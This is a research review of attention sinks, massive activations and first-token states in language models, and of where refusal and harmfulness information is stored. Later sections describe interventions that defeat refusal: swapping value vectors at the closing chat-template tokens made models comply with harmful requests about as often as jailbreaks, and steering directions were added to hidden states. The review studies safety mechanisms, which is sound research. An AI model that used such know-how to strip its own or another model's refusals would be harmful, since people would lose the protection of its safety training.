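Barbero and colleagues explain sinks by what happens across many layers. Each attention layer replaces part of a token's state with an average over other tokens. Repeated enough times, this makes the states too similar to carry distinct information, a problem they call over-mixing. They measure it by how much the final state of token *j* changes after a small change to the initial state of token *i*.

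The change can travel along any chain of tokens from *i* to *j*, with one step per layer. Barbero and colleagues prove an upper bound on its effect:

*effect of i on j ≤ C^L × (sum over all chains of the product of attention weights along the chain)*

Here *L* is the number of layers and *C* limits how much any layer can amplify a change. The weights combine all heads and include a term for a token keeping its own state. Because of the causal mask, attention to the first token contributes nothing to these chains unless the change began there. If there is only one head and it gives the first token 90% of its attention, each step from one ordinary token to another has a weight of at most 0.1, so two such steps multiply to at most 0.01.

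The bound treats the attention weights as fixed, although changing a word can also change which tokens receive attention. The bound also suggests that larger models and models trained on longer texts need stronger sinks. Strong sinks become more common from the smallest to the largest Llama 3.1 model, which fits the prediction about size.

The evidence on text length is less favourable. Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models to predict the next token at different ranges of positions. When training included short contexts, the share of sink heads was 42% for a maximum length of 256 tokens and 46% for both 1,024 and 4,096. When training counted only predictions at positions 1,024 to 4,096, the share fell to 13%, although perplexity remained 10.1. They conclude that sinks mainly help heads concentrate on nearby words and ignore distant ones that aren't useful. The 13%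 figure may partly reflect unfamiliar input, because the sink measure uses 64-token texts, which are shorter than any context those models learned to predict from.

The two accounts overlap despite this disagreement, because ignoring distant words also limits how much information mixes between words. Both are consistent with the possibility that sinks regulate how far information about a harmful request travels.

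### Biases on scores and biases on content

Sun, Chen and colleagues described massive activations as fixed biases because replacing them with their averages did almost no harm, while setting them to zero was disastrous. But "bias" can mean two things here. A sink's constant key changes how much attention other tokens receive. Its constant value adds the same vector, in varying amounts, to a head's output, and only this second effect puts content into the residual stream.

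*When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* separates the two by giving each head an extra learned key, an extra learned value or both, none of which comes from a token's state. The table gives the share of heads with a sink at the extra key and the share with a sink at the first token.

| Added to each head | Sink at the extra key | Sink at the first token | Loss | Massive activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
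| Nothing | – | 18.2% | 3.73 | Yes |
| Key and value | 72.8% | 0.0% | 3.72 | No |
| Key, with the value fixed at zero | 73.3% | 0.0% | 3.72 | No |
| Value only | – | 17.5% | 3.73 | Yes |

An extra key with a value of zero took over the first token's role completely, while an extra value without a key changed almost nothing. When the extra key's value was a fixed vector instead of zero, heads stopped using the key as that vector got longer. At the greatest length, most of the remaining sinks were back at the first token. The heads therefore seem to need somewhere to put attention that adds very little to their output.

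The experiment measured text prediction in small base models, so a chat model could still make some use of the constant that its first token adds. But the results make it unlikely that sinks form because they add such a constant.

### What "necessary" means in each result

Some models do well without sinks, which seems to contradict a proof that sinks are necessary. Sun, Canziani and colleagues suppressed sinks and outlier activations separately without making their models worse at predicting text. Changing the normalisation removed most of the outliers but kept the sinks. Training only on long contexts reduced sinks to 13% of heads, while the largest activation rose tenfold to 38,470.

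Ran-Milo's theorem covers one task and models made only of softmax attention. Within those limits, training cannot avoid the sink. A complete language model can produce an output near zero without a sink, either because a later feed-forward block cancels what a head added or because the architecture includes an explicit switch. Such a model also doesn't need to perform any such task perfectly.

The massive activations in Llama 2 7B and the parts of the GPT-2 circuit that Ran-Milo and colleagues traced are necessary only in the sense that the trained models rely on them, since models built differently can do without them.

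Barbero and colleagues make the broader claim that sinks are "necessary for effective long-context learning". Their experiment with Gemma 7B shows that removing the BOS token from a model that learned to use one lets changes spread further, but it doesn't show that a model trained without sinks would have the same problem. The sink-free models described so far predict text about as well as ordinary ones, although their developers trained them on contexts of a few thousand tokens at most and judged them by average prediction error.

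Refusals are a tiny part of ordinary text, so two models can have the same perplexity and very different refusal rates. If removing attention sinks leaves perplexity unchanged, the model may still need them for refusal.

### Massive activations and small perturbations

*Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* (Fahradyan, Ali and colleagues, 2026) links massive activations to robustness, which seems closer to safety. It builds on the fact that many neural networks divide their input space into regions and act as a linear function within each. A small change to the input has a predictable effect unless it crosses a boundary between regions, where some unit switches on or off.

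Large activations can push a state away from these boundaries. For a unit with weights *w* and offset *b*, the distance from a state *x* to the boundary is

*distance = |w·x + b| / length of w*

If the weights are (0.1, 1) and the offset is zero, the state (1, 0.5) is about 0.6 from the boundary. Raising the first coordinate to 100 increases the distance to about 10.4, so flipping the unit takes a much larger perturbation.

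Fahradyan and colleagues tested this by deleting the largest activations from trained networks. They then attacked the networks by adding small, carefully chosen vectors to the token embeddings, and counted how many next-token predictions stayed the same, whether or not they were correct. The two language models were a small GPT trained on Shakespeare and Pythia 160M, a base model trained on general text.

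| Model | Activations set to zero | Accuracy without attack | Predictions unchanged by the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small GPT | None | 63.5% | 59.4% |
| Small GPT | Largest four | 26.0% | 2.0% |
| Small GPT | Random four | 63.7% | 57.3% |
| Pythia 160M | None | 41.2% | 6.6% |
| Pythia 160M | Largest six | 21.1% | 1.0% |
| Pythia 160M | Random six | 40.6% | 6.1% |

Deleting the largest activations made predictions less stable, but it also badly damaged the model. The small GPT lost more than half its accuracy before any attack, and a damaged model's uncertain predictions change easily. The random deletions don't rule out this explanation, because removing four ordinary activations does little damage of any kind. Replacing the massive activations with their averages would be a better comparison, since it preserved performance in Llama 2 7B. If predictions also stayed stable, their stability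 would depend on the constant size of these activations.

Fahradyan and colleagues also found that massive activations and robustness rose together during the training of Pythia 1.4B, which supports a connection but doesn't show that one causes the other. Their proof covers only networks without attention or normalisation, which is a substantial gap because normalisation makes an activation in the thousands much smaller. Normalisation might produce stability in another way, by shrinking the other coordinates along with any perturbation to them.

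The results also don't transfer directly to the first token in Llama 2. In the small GPT and the Pythia models, every token has massive activations, whereas only a few tokens do in Llama 2.

Even a firm result of this kind would not be evidence about refusal. Neither language model had any safety training, so there were no refusals to preserve. The attack adjusts embeddings by tiny continuous amounts, while someone typing a prompt can only choose whole tokens and usually changes the wording a great deal. Consistency also doesn't measure safety, since a model that complied with every harmful request, however the requests were perturbed, would score perfectly. To test a link with safety, researchers would have to delete or alter massive activations in a chat model without damaging its general ability, then check whether it still refuses perturbed harmful requests.

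### Gates, learned constants and hybrid models

If sinks exist to switch heads off, giving each head an explicit switch should make them unnecessary. Gated attention, which Qiu and colleagues studied in 2025, does this by multiplying a head's output by a number that depends on the current token's hidden state *h*:

*gated output = σ(w·h) × head output*

The sigmoid function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. If *w·h* is −5, the gate is about 0.007 and the head adds almost nothing, wherever its attention goes. A finer-grained version has a separate gate for each coordinate of the output.

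Sun, Canziani and colleagues tested several kinds of gate in their 7-billion-parameter models:

| Gate | Perplexity | Sink heads | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Per coordinate, set by the current hidden state | 10.0 | 4.5% | 202 |
| Per head, set by the current hidden state | 10.1 | 6.4% | 186 |
| One for all heads, set by the current hidden state | 10.2 | 31.2% | 316 |
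| Per coordinate, the same for every input | 10.1 | 42.2% | 1,922 |
| Set only by the token's embedding | 10.0 | 31.1% | 1,966 |

Gates removed nearly all sinks only when they depended on the current hidden state and controlled each head separately. A fixed gate can weaken a head overall but can't turn it off for one token and on for the next. This is good evidence that sinks act as switches, because models with a more direct switch largely stopped forming sinks.

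Another design keeps softmax but adds a learned constant *b* to its denominator, one for each head. If the scores are *s₁*, *s₂* and so on, the weight on token *j* becomes

*weight on j = exp(sⱼ) / (exp(b) + sum of exp(sₖ) over all tokens)*

The weights on real tokens now sum to less than one, and the remainder adds nothing to the head's output. In 2023, Evan Miller proposed the special case *b* = 0, which adds 1 to the denominator. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models use a learned constant in each head.

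The earlier three-token example shows how close this is to a sink. The first token had a score of 4 and a value of (0.1, 0), and the head's output was (0.19, 0.05). Removing that token and setting *b* to 4 leaves the other two weights at 0.047 and 0.017, so the output is (0.09, 0.05). The output loses only the 0.09 that the first token's value contributed. Sink scores in OLMo barely varied, so a constant should also be a reasonable substitute for the key. The closest measured comparison is the extra key with a zero value, which eliminated first-token sinks without increasing loss. It is slightly more flexible than a constant because its score can vary with the query.

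Hybrid models replace most softmax layers with linear attention. Instead of keeping a separate key and value for every earlier token, a linear attention layer maintains one matrix *S* of fixed size. At each token *t* it updates the matrix and reads from it:

*Sₜ = FₜSₜ₋₁ + kₜᵀvₜ*

*outputₜ = qₜSₜ*

The vectors *q*, *k* and *v* are the token's query, key and value, and *F* determines how much of the old matrix remains. These layers don't require weights to sum to one, so they have no surplus attention to place. Because a fixed-size matrix loses detail in long texts, developers keep some ordinary attention layers, called full attention in this setting.

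Su, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models*, found that where massive activations peak depends on where the remaining full-attention layers are. In models with one full-attention layer in every twelve, the largest activation at the main sink token peaked immediately before a full-attention layer in at least 99.4% of cases. When they trained small models with the full-attention layer at different depths, the peak moved with it. Between peaks, the activations fell to about 18% of their peak value in a 1.3-billion-parameter model with one full-attention layer in twelve. With one in three, they stayed at about 78%, much like the plateau in ordinary transformers.

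These models still depend on the peaks. Deleting only the four largest coordinates before each full-attention layer reduced average accuracy on standard tests by 22% to 64% of its normal value. The same pattern of peaks appeared in 12 public models of up to 397 billion parameters, from the Kimi Linear, Qwen3.5, Nemotron-H and Zamba2 families. In Kimi Linear, the base and instruction-tuned versions had peaks in almost the same places, which is further evidence that chat training leaves this structure largely unchanged.

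Gates on the full-attention layers made the peaks much smaller in Su, Sun and colleagues' training runs but didn't eliminate them. Qwen3.5 has such gates and still shows the pattern. A chat model with gates or linear attention can therefore still have massive activations.

### What refusal without sinks would show

A learned constant in the softmax denominator can only scale down what an attention head reads from other tokens. It has the same value for every request, so it can't record whether the current request is harmful. It has no value vector, so it can't add even a constant bias to the residual stream. If a model with such constants and no sink tokens reliably refused harmful requests, refusal would not require a sink that stores safety information or one that supplies a constant vector.

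Safety behavior could still depend on how sinks regulate the output of attention heads. A head that carries information about harm would pass it on when a word in the request scores well above the sink's score, *b*, and would output almost nothing when every word scores well below *b*. This would be easier to study in gated models, where researchers could compare each head's gate on harmful and harmless requests and then force individual gates open or shut.

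The gpt-oss models are a natural place to test whether refusal depends on attention sinks, but their refusals alone would not answer the question. Researchers would first have to check that no full stop, line break or template token still acts as a sink. If they then compared refusal rates with those of an ordinary model from another developer, differences in data and safety training could also explain the result. The experiments on gates, extra keys and hybrid models don't answer the question either, because they measured text prediction and general ability, not refusal.

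A controlled comparison would train two models on the same data, one with standard attention and one with learned constants, and give both the same safety training. Researchers would then compare how often each model refuses harmful and harmless requests, along with its general ability. Equal results would be strong evidence that refusal does not need sinks to store anything. Sinks in existing chat models could still store safety-relevant information, so researchers would need to examine those models' own sink tokens to find out.

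## What information the first position can and cannot hold

In most chat models, the strongest attention sink is the first token. The causal mask prevents it from attending to later tokens, so its state is the same whether the user's request is harmful or harmless. It could still affect refusal as a constant input to later tokens, or through the amount of attention it receives. Sinks later in the text can hold more information because they can attend to the tokens before them.

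### The causal-mask argument

The first token attends only to itself, so each attention head outputs that token's own value, which is its normalised state multiplied by a fixed matrix. The feed-forward block also uses no information from other positions. The first token's state after each layer therefore depends only on its state before that layer and the weights.

The first layer receives the first token's embedding, which depends only on the token's identity. GPT-2's position vector for the first token is also the same in every text. Each layer preserves this property, so at every layer the first token's state, key and value depend only on its identity and the model's weights.

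A chat model's input almost always starts with the same token, either BOS or a template marker. Requests for a bread recipe and a bomb recipe therefore produce identical keys and values at the first position. A classifier given only this position could detect harmful requests no better than chance. The difference-in-means method would produce a vector of zeros there, because the averages for harmful and harmless requests would be the same. The first token's key and value also stay the same while the model writes its reply.

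If the input has no BOS token or template, the first token is the user's first word, and its state can reflect that the request began with "How" rather than "Write". The argument also assumes that only attention mixes positions. Some quantization methods choose one rounding scale for many tokens at once, so a later word can slightly change how the first token's numbers round. A model trained without quantization could not have learned to use such differences.

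The same reasoning applies to a fixed system prompt. The state at position 50 depends only on the first 50 tokens, so if a 300-token system prompt comes before the request, all 300 positions have the same keys and values for every user. Companies that serve chat models can compute these keys and values once and reuse them.

Positions in the system prompt can hold the operator's instructions. If the prompt forbids advice on weapons, the states at these positions can represent that rule, and tokens in the request can attend to it. But only positions within or after the request can register whether the request breaks the rule. A full stop in the system prompt may become a sink and encode information from the sentence before it, but its state will be the same for every request. In a longer conversation, a full stop in the first turn can reflect the first request but not the third.

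### Letting the first token read the prompt

*BOS Summary* (Zhu, Zare Zade and colleagues, 2026) measured how much the state of the first token, BOS, varies across inputs, then removed the restriction that keeps it constant. The measure is the average distance between the BOS state and its mean across inputs, divided by the length of the mean. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B and Qwen3-VL-8B, which process images as well as text, the BOS state hardly varied with the restriction in place. The causal-mask argument predicts no variation in exact arithmetic, and rounding could explain a small amount.

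Then, while the model was reading the prompt, they changed the mask in one layer so that the BOS token could attend to the whole prompt. Every other token kept the usual mask, and the model's weights stayed the same. At that layer, the BOS token's attention output becomes a weighted average of values from the entire prompt. All later layers compute the BOS token's key and value from a state that contains this average.

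Zhu and colleagues tested whether the new BOS state identified a particular input, using 500 questions about images. For each question, they averaged the states of all tokens except BOS in the unmodified model. They then looked for the average that best matched each modified BOS state. At the best layer, the match was correct for about 68% of inputs in Qwen2.5-VL and 97% in Qwen3-VL, compared with 0.2% for random guessing.

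The BOS token also became a weaker sink. Its share of attention fell in all five combinations of model and input type, by 2 percentage points (Llama 3.1 8B) to 52 (Qwen3-VL). This makes sense if heads have learned queries that match one fixed key, because a summary of the prompt changes the key. On image questions, most of the attention BOS lost in the Gemma models went to the image, while in Qwen3-VL it went almost entirely to the question and instructions.

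Accuracy also mostly improved. The table shows Llama 3.1 8B's scores on four text benchmarks, each averaged over three runs. Scores are percentages of correct answers, except on QuAC, where they measure word overlap with a reference answer.

| Benchmark | Answer directly | Reason step by step | Reason step by step with BOS Summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| RACE (reading) | 83.3 | 78.6 | 84.0 |
| LogiQA (logic) | 42.7 | 42.2 | 46.3 |
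| MathQA (mathematics) | 31.8 | 61.2 | 64.4 |
| QuAC (questions in conversation) | 51.6 | 42.7 | 48.7 |

Part of the gain on RACE and QuAC only recovers what step-by-step reasoning had lost. On LogiQA, the standard deviation across runs was about 3 points, so the improvement of 4 points is uncertain. It is also unclear whether the gains came from the information in the BOS token or from the attention it released. Llama 3.1 8B had the smallest drop in attention to BOS, yet its average score beat the best competing method by 3.6 points. Qwen3-VL had the largest drop and a gain of 1.4 points.

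None of these benchmarks measures refusal, so they don't show whether a model would refuse more often if its BOS token could attend to a harmful request. The results do suggest that later layers can use request-specific information at the first position when it is there, but in an ordinary model the causal mask prevents that position from attending to the request.

### How a constant can affect some requests more than others

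Safety training changes the model's weights, which changes the first token's keys and values. Massive activations produce nearly constant states, which Sun, Canziani and colleagues describe as implicit parameters of the model. Like any parameter, such a state could come to support refusal without containing any information about the current request.

The first position's effect can differ between requests. If training changes the first token's value, the change most affects tokens that attend heavily to the sink. Changing the first token's key has an even less uniform effect, because the change in each token's attention score depends on that token's query. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) makes a similar distinction between constants that developers train deliberately. A vector added at a block's output is the same for every input, but changing a bias inside attention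 adds a vector that varies with the input.

In principle, an altered first token could act like an extra instruction. Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *One Token Can Be Enough*, proved that changing the state of one existing token can give an attention head exactly the same output as adding a token to the prompt. The changed token receives the combined attention that the original and added tokens would have received, and its value is the weighted average of theirs.

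For instance, suppose the first token has a score of 4 and a value of (0.1, 0), and the added token has a score of 3 and a value of (0, 2). Raising *e* to these scores gives 54.6 and 20.1, which sum to 74.7. A single token with a score of 4.31 (the natural logarithm of 74.7) and a value of (0.07, 0.54) has the same effect on the output as the pair.

The proof requires that the token's key can change without its value changing, and it covers only one layer, with the other tokens' states held fixed. The match is exact only for some queries, because a different query would change the two original scores by different amounts, and one fixed key can't reproduce both changes. Zhu and Zhu show that the error is at most proportional to the query's distance from the set of queries where the match is exact. They worked with the last token of the prompt, and note that the first token is the equivalent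 case when the instruction comes at the start.

So safety training could, at least approximately, turn the BOS token into a built-in instruction to refuse harmful requests. There is some reason to doubt that it does, because an instruction that strongly affects the output would need a non-negligible value in at least a few heads, and in the experiment with extra keys, heads stopped using a sink whose fixed value was large.

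Post-training appears to alter the constant. Su, Sun and colleagues found that Kimi Linear's massive activations stay in place after instruction tuning but change in magnitude. Normalisation would remove much of this difference, however, so the keys and values that later tokens attend to may have changed far less.

### The amount of attention a sink receives

Even a sink with nothing to contribute can change how much of a refusal signal gets through. Suppose a head at the end of the prompt reads two earlier tokens. One is a content token whose value of 1 represents a refusal signal. The other is a sink with a value of 0, a reasonable simplification given the small first-token values reported in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*. If their scores before the softmax, or logits, are *c* and *s*, the head passes on

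*exp(c) / (exp(c) + exp(s))*

If the content token has a logit of 2 and the sink has a logit of 4, the content token's attention weight is 7.4 / (7.4 + 54.6), or 0.12. If the sink's logit drops to 2, the weight rises to 0.50. The refusal signal in the output grows about fourfold, although the content token is the same and the sink stores nothing.

The effect is weaker when other tokens also receive attention. With a hundred added tokens whose logits and values are all 0, the head passes on 0.046 in the first case and 0.064 in the second, a factor of only 1.4. Sinks therefore regulate most strongly in heads where they take most of the attention.

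If a sink's logit falls from 4 to 2 within one model, the query at the reading token must have changed, so the head is responding to information about harm that the model has already computed elsewhere.

The other possibility is that training changed the sink's key, which would lower the sink's logit on every request. If the content token's refusal signal is 0 on harmless requests, the head passes on 0 whatever the sink's logit is. The lower logit would then strengthen the signal only on requests that already produce one, and a researcher who saw refusals rise only on harmful requests might wrongly conclude that the sink had detected the harm.

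Evidence suggests that the amount of attention going to sinks carries useful information, though about false statements rather than harmful requests. *Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* describes a classifier that detects hallucinations using sink scores computed from attention weights alone. The classifier relied most on sinks whose value vectors had large norms. BOS tokens usually have value vectors with small norms, so this result may depend more on sinks that also contribute content than on the near-empty first token.

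### Swapping the first token between a base model and its aligned version

Researchers could directly test whether safety training has put something useful into the constant by swapping it between models. They would run a base model and the chat model trained from it on the BOS token alone, and store each model's key and value at every layer. They would then give the chat model harmful requests with the base model's stored vectors in place of its own. One stored set works for every prompt because later text doesn't affect it. In Llama 3.1 8B, where groups of four heads share keys and values, the set has 65,536 numbers.

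Swapping keys and values separately would help explain any effect. If refusals fell when only the values changed, the chat model would be relying on the constant vector that its sink adds. If they fell when only the keys changed, the sink would be regulating how much heads read from other tokens. The reverse swap, from the chat model into the base model, would show whether the constant vector can produce refusals without the rest of the safety training.

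Some of the drop in refusals could come from a mismatch between the replacement keys and the chat model's queries, which are adapted to its own keys. Researchers would therefore also need to measure text prediction, arithmetic and refusals of harmless requests. As a control, they could use the BOS vectors from a third model, fine-tuned from the same base on data without refusals. If those vectors reduced refusals just as much, the drop would probably not be due to losing anything specific to safety.

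Even if swapping the base and chat versions of the sink had no effect on refusal, refusal might still depend on the sink. Sinks form before safety training, so refusal could rely on a constant that the base model already had. Removing that constant would then disrupt refusal.

No published study appears to have tested how refusal changes when the first position's vectors are replaced with the base model's. Shi and colleagues zeroed part of the first token's input in a safety-tuned Qwen3-4B model, and refusals changed, but zeros are unlike anything the model received in training. The base model's vectors would be a far less disruptive replacement.

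The closest published experiment, in *Many Biases, One Circuit* (Gupta, Zhang and Jin, 2026), concerns a different behaviour called "caving", in which a model that answers a multiple-choice question correctly switches to a wrong option after a hint such as "I think the answer is B." The paper identifies a few attention heads behind this behaviour. Copying the base model's query and output weights for those heads into aligned models barely changed caving. Copying the key and value weights also made little difference in Tulu 3 8B, an open model with published checkpoints from each stage of training.

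Swapping attention patterns had a much larger effect. Gupta and colleagues compared two successive checkpoints of Tulu 3 8B and of OLMo 2 7B, one from before the final reinforcement learning stage and one from after it. The later checkpoint was more easily swayed by hints. In six middle layers, they ran each checkpoint with the attention weights that the other produced on the same prompt, while it kept its own values and all its other computations. They measured

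*M = change caused by the swap / original difference between the checkpoints*

so that *M* = 1 means the swap moved a checkpoint all the way to the other's level. On hints that suggest an answer, *M* was between 0.61 and 0.73, and the models still answered correctly when there was no hint.

The first control was less clear because, in Tulu, some random sets of six layers did just as well. These sets all included layer 17, which contains one of the important heads. Gupta and colleagues then tested 20 new random sets per model that avoided all the layers they had linked to caving, and *M* stayed between −0.3 and 0.3 for every set.

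Training can therefore change a behaviour largely by changing where heads attend, as the regulation account of refusal requires. But the swap replaced attention to every token, so we can't tell how much of the effect came from sinks. A similar experiment on refusal could transfer only the share of attention that goes to the first token and rescale the other weights so that they all still sum to one.

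### Later sinks and the "catch, tag, release" mechanism

The causal-mask limit does not apply to sinks that come after the user's request has begun, such as those at full stops and line breaks within the request, at the template markers that follow it, or in the reply. It still applies to the early sinks that Wong and colleagues found at DeepSeek-14B's first two template tokens, because those come before the request.

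Models differ in which later tokens become sinks. *Adaptive Filtering of the KV Cache* (2026) examined texts made up of keys, values, delimiters and prose, and found the strongest sinks at delimiters in Llama, at whitespace in Mistral and in ordinary prose in Qwen. In Phi-3, no type of token was dominant. The base version of Llama 3.1 8B showed almost the same pattern as the chat version, so its delimiter sinks do not come from safety training, regardless of what information they may hold.

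*A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two mechanisms that look alike on an attention map. A head may attend to a nearly empty token so that it adds nothing, or it may read from a token that has gathered information from the whole text and broadcasts it. A BOS token behind a causal mask can only be involved in the first mechanism, but a later sink could be involved in either, so a large share of attention alone doesn't reveal whether that sink holds information.

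*Attention Sinks and Outlier Features* (Zhang, Khan and Papyan, 2025), an earlier version of *Attention Sinks*, proposes that later sinks pass information on in three steps, called "catch, tag, release". A sink first catches the attention of a group of later tokens. The head then copies the sink's value into each of their outputs, which gives the group a common component, the tag. Finally, the tagged tokens continue through the residual stream, where deeper layers can use the tag to pick them out.

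Zhang and colleagues illustrate the mechanism with a small task, in which a two-layer attention model must average the numbers that come after a separator. Given 5, separator, 2, 4, the correct answer is 3. Each token has two coordinates, one for its number and one for its tag. In the first layer, the separator is a sink for everything after it, and its value adds a very large number to the tag coordinates of the 2 and the 4. The 5 comes before the separator and can't attend to it, so it doesn't get a large tag. In the second layer, the final token attends almost equally to all the tokens with large tags and to nothing else, so the output is close to the average of their numbers, 3. They prove that the output approaches the correct average as the tag grows.

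The separator in this task holds no information about the numbers. Its tag is the same vector for every sequence, and only the tokens that receive it vary. In a chat model, a later sink could similarly mark all the tokens after a certain point as belonging to the user's request, for example. Refusal might rely on that marking even if the sink held no information about whether the request was harmful.

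The evidence from a full-sized model has similar limits. Zhang and colleagues saw tokens group by sink in one head of layer 3 of Phi-3 Medium, and the grouping was still visible in layer 17. This supports the catching and tagging steps but doesn't prove that deeper layers use the grouping. Pruned models that had lost some of these sinks benefited less from worked examples in the prompt, but pruning also removes much else, so the lost sinks may not explain the difference.

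The later version of the work, *Attention Sinks*, adds evidence from probing experiments that tags can carry information such as whether a statement is true. Researchers train a probe, which is a simple classifier, to predict a property from a model's internal states. Truth depends on the whole statement, so a tag that reflects it must differ from one text to another.

A probe on the tags could succeed for two reasons. The sink might gather information from the statement into its value, which would make the sink a store of request-specific state. Or the sinks might stay nearly constant while tokens attend to them in different proportions after true and false statements, so that the information comes from the attending tokens. The probe's success wouldn't show which explanation is right, or whether the model uses the information.

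*Attention Sinks* describes the first token as a prompt-independent sink and punctuation as a prompt-dependent one. Zhang and colleagues likewise accept that the first token may only act as a bias or switch heads off, and they offer their mechanism to explain later sinks. The truth result is therefore not evidence that a BOS token can hold such information.

Truth is also a different property from harm. To test whether later sinks matter for refusal, researchers could swap only the key and value of one sink, such as the final full stop, between harmful and harmless requests matched in length and punctuation. If swapping the value changed whether the model refused while the attention weights stayed fixed, the sink would be storing information about the request that the model uses.

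## Where refusal information is found

Researchers have looked for refusal information by token position and by model component, and most of the evidence places it at the end of the prompt and in the feed-forward blocks. Hardly any of these studies measured attention sinks, but their results still narrow down the role sinks could play.

Some studies only show that a probe can detect harm or refusal from a hidden state. Others change the state and check whether the model's behaviour changes too, which shows whether the model uses the information.

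### Harmfulness at the end of the request, refusal at the end of the prompt

The fixed template tokens between the user's request and the model's reply come late enough to reflect the whole request. Llama 3 has five: an end-of-turn marker, a start-of-header marker, the word "assistant", an end-of-header marker and a double line break.

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) observed in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* that chat models refuse considerably fewer harmful requests when this closing template is missing. So they compared hidden states at the last token of the request with those at the last token of the template. At each position, refused harmful requests and accepted harmless requests formed separate clusters.

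When the model mistakenly accepted harmful requests, their hidden states at the last token of the request were still closer to the harmful cluster, so the states at that position grouped by harmfulness. At the last template token, the states for the same requests were closer to those of accepted requests, which means they grouped by what the model was about to do. Zhao and colleagues also checked neighbouring positions, and only the last token of the request grouped by harmfulness in this way.

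A model's hidden states can therefore encode that a prompt is harmful even when the model complies. Zhao and colleagues built a classifier from the harmfulness clusters in Qwen2's hidden states and tested it on persuasive prompts that Qwen2 had failed to refuse. It identified 75% of them as harmful, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a model that Meta trained to detect unsafe content.

Adding either the harmfulness direction or the refusal direction to the hidden states made models refuse harmless requests, although the two directions have a cosine similarity of only about 0.1 in Llama 2. To distinguish their effects, Zhao and colleagues asked models whether a request could cause harm and allowed only "Certainly" or "No" as answers. For a request about making a cake, adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer from the normal "No" to "Certainly", but adding the refusal direction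 did not.

The unchanged answer is weak evidence, because a vector that promotes refusal words would favour "No" however the model assessed the cake. The result for a request about making a bomb is more informative, because adding the refusal direction changed the answer from "Certainly" to "No", which amounts to denying that a bomb could cause harm. The refusal direction therefore seems to act on the wording of the reply, while the harmfulness direction acts on the judgement behind it.

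In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) found the same two directions, harmfulness and refusal, in five model families, but how distinct they are depends on the layer. In Llama 3.1 8B they are most distinct between layers 20 and 28 and most alike around layer 12, so a probe in the middle of the network could easily confuse them.

Harmfulness becomes detectable again during the reply. Chua and colleagues averaged hidden states over the first 32 reply tokens and found a harm signal even for some prompts that had produced none at the end of the request. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports that inserting assistant-header tokens partway through a reply exposes a similar signal, which becomes clearer as the reply gets longer. This holds even for gpt-oss, whose learned softmax constants reduce the need for sinks. The result shows only that the signal can be decoded, but it suggests that template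 tokens can gather safety information without a strong sink.

### What models read from the closing template

Leong, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Safeguarded Ships Run Aground?*, tested whether models use the information at these tokens. They studied six chat models from the Gemma 2, Llama and Mistral families, and paired each harmful request with a harmless one that had the same number of tokens.

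Leong and colleagues first looked at attention from the last token of the prompt. For each head, they added up the attention to the request and to the closing template separately, then subtracted the average for harmless prompts from the average for harmful ones. Large shifts were more often towards the template than away from it, and more often away from the request than towards it. In one head of Llama 3 8B, the focus moved from the word "tea" in a harmless request to the word "assistant" in the template of a harmful one.

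Attention weights alone don't show what a head contributes, so Leong and colleagues also swapped value vectors. For the last token's attention in a harmful prompt, they replaced the values at either the request or the template with those from the paired harmless prompt. They did this for one head after another, starting with the most influential, and left the last token's own values unchanged. They used a difference-in-means probe at the last layer to estimate whether the model would comply.

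Swapping the template's values in a small number of heads moved the probe strongly towards compliance. Swapping the request's values had little effect, and in most models this difference remained when more heads were swapped. But the template tokens already contained information from the original request before the swap, so replacing the request's values removed only what the last token would have received from it directly. Much of the refusal information seems to travel from the request to the last token through the template tokens.

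Leong and colleagues also used the same intervention, replacing template values, while the models wrote full replies to harmful requests. The models then complied about as often as under established jailbreak attacks, and sometimes more often. This is much stronger evidence than a successful probe, because it shows that the models' refusals depend on request-specific information in the values at the closing template.

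### Whether the template tokens are also sinks

If the closing template tokens were attention sinks, the swapping experiment would show that sinks store safety information. However, no published study appears to have measured both sink strength and refusal information at the same template tokens. The template sinks that Wong and colleagues found in DeepSeek-14B come before the request. In Llama 2 7B, closing template tokens would rarely have massive activations.

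The closest measurement comes from *Text Template Tokens Are Implicit Semantic Registers in Diffusion Transformers* (2026), which examines image generators that use a language model to encode the user's prompt. Chat-template tokens were the dominant sinks and also helped convey the prompt's meaning to the image. A template token can therefore attract sink-like attention and still carry content. However, this attention occurs in the image generator, where refusal plays no part.

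The swapping experiment gives some indication that at least one closing template token was not a nearly empty sink like BOS in the layers that mattered. A token with a massive activation has nearly the same value vector in every prompt, so exchanging its values between a harmful and a harmless prompt should do almost nothing. The exchange had a large effect, so at least one of the closing tokens must have had values that differed considerably between the two prompts in the relevant heads. That token could still have been the other kind of sink that Fesser and colleagues describe, which gathers information and broadcasts it.

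Leong and colleagues swapped the template tokens together, so their experiment can't rule out that one is an empty sink while another carries the information. Wong and colleagues classify a token as a sink if its hidden state has a cosine similarity above 0.95 with that of the BOS token. To separate the template tokens' roles, researchers could apply this test to each closing template token at every layer, record how much attention it receives, and then swap the values of one token at a time.

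### Attention blocks and feed-forward blocks

Weng, He and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses*, studied the updates that attention and feed-forward blocks add to the residual stream in 18 pairs of base and chat models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, with 1 to 27 billion parameters. ("MLP" is another name for the feed-forward block.)

They first trained probes to distinguish harmful from harmless prompts using a single block's update. Probes on attention updates did this better, averaged over layers, than probes on feed-forward updates in all 36 models, and the gap was largest in early layers. Adding an early attention update to the residual stream also made harmful and harmless prompts easier to separate there, while adding a feed-forward update made almost no difference.

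To measure refusal, Weng and colleagues applied the model's output layer to the residual stream partway through the network. This gives each word in the vocabulary a score *z*. They then compared words typical of refusals with words typical of compliance:

*refusal evidence = log(sum of exp(z) over refusal words) − log(sum of exp(z) over compliance words)*

The amount of refusal a block writes is the change in refusal evidence when the block adds its update. Suppose that on harmful prompts the two sums are 2 and 8 before a block and 6 and 6 after it. The evidence rises from −1.39 to 0, so the block writes 1.39. If it writes 0.2 on harmless prompts, then 1.19 is specific to harmful prompts.

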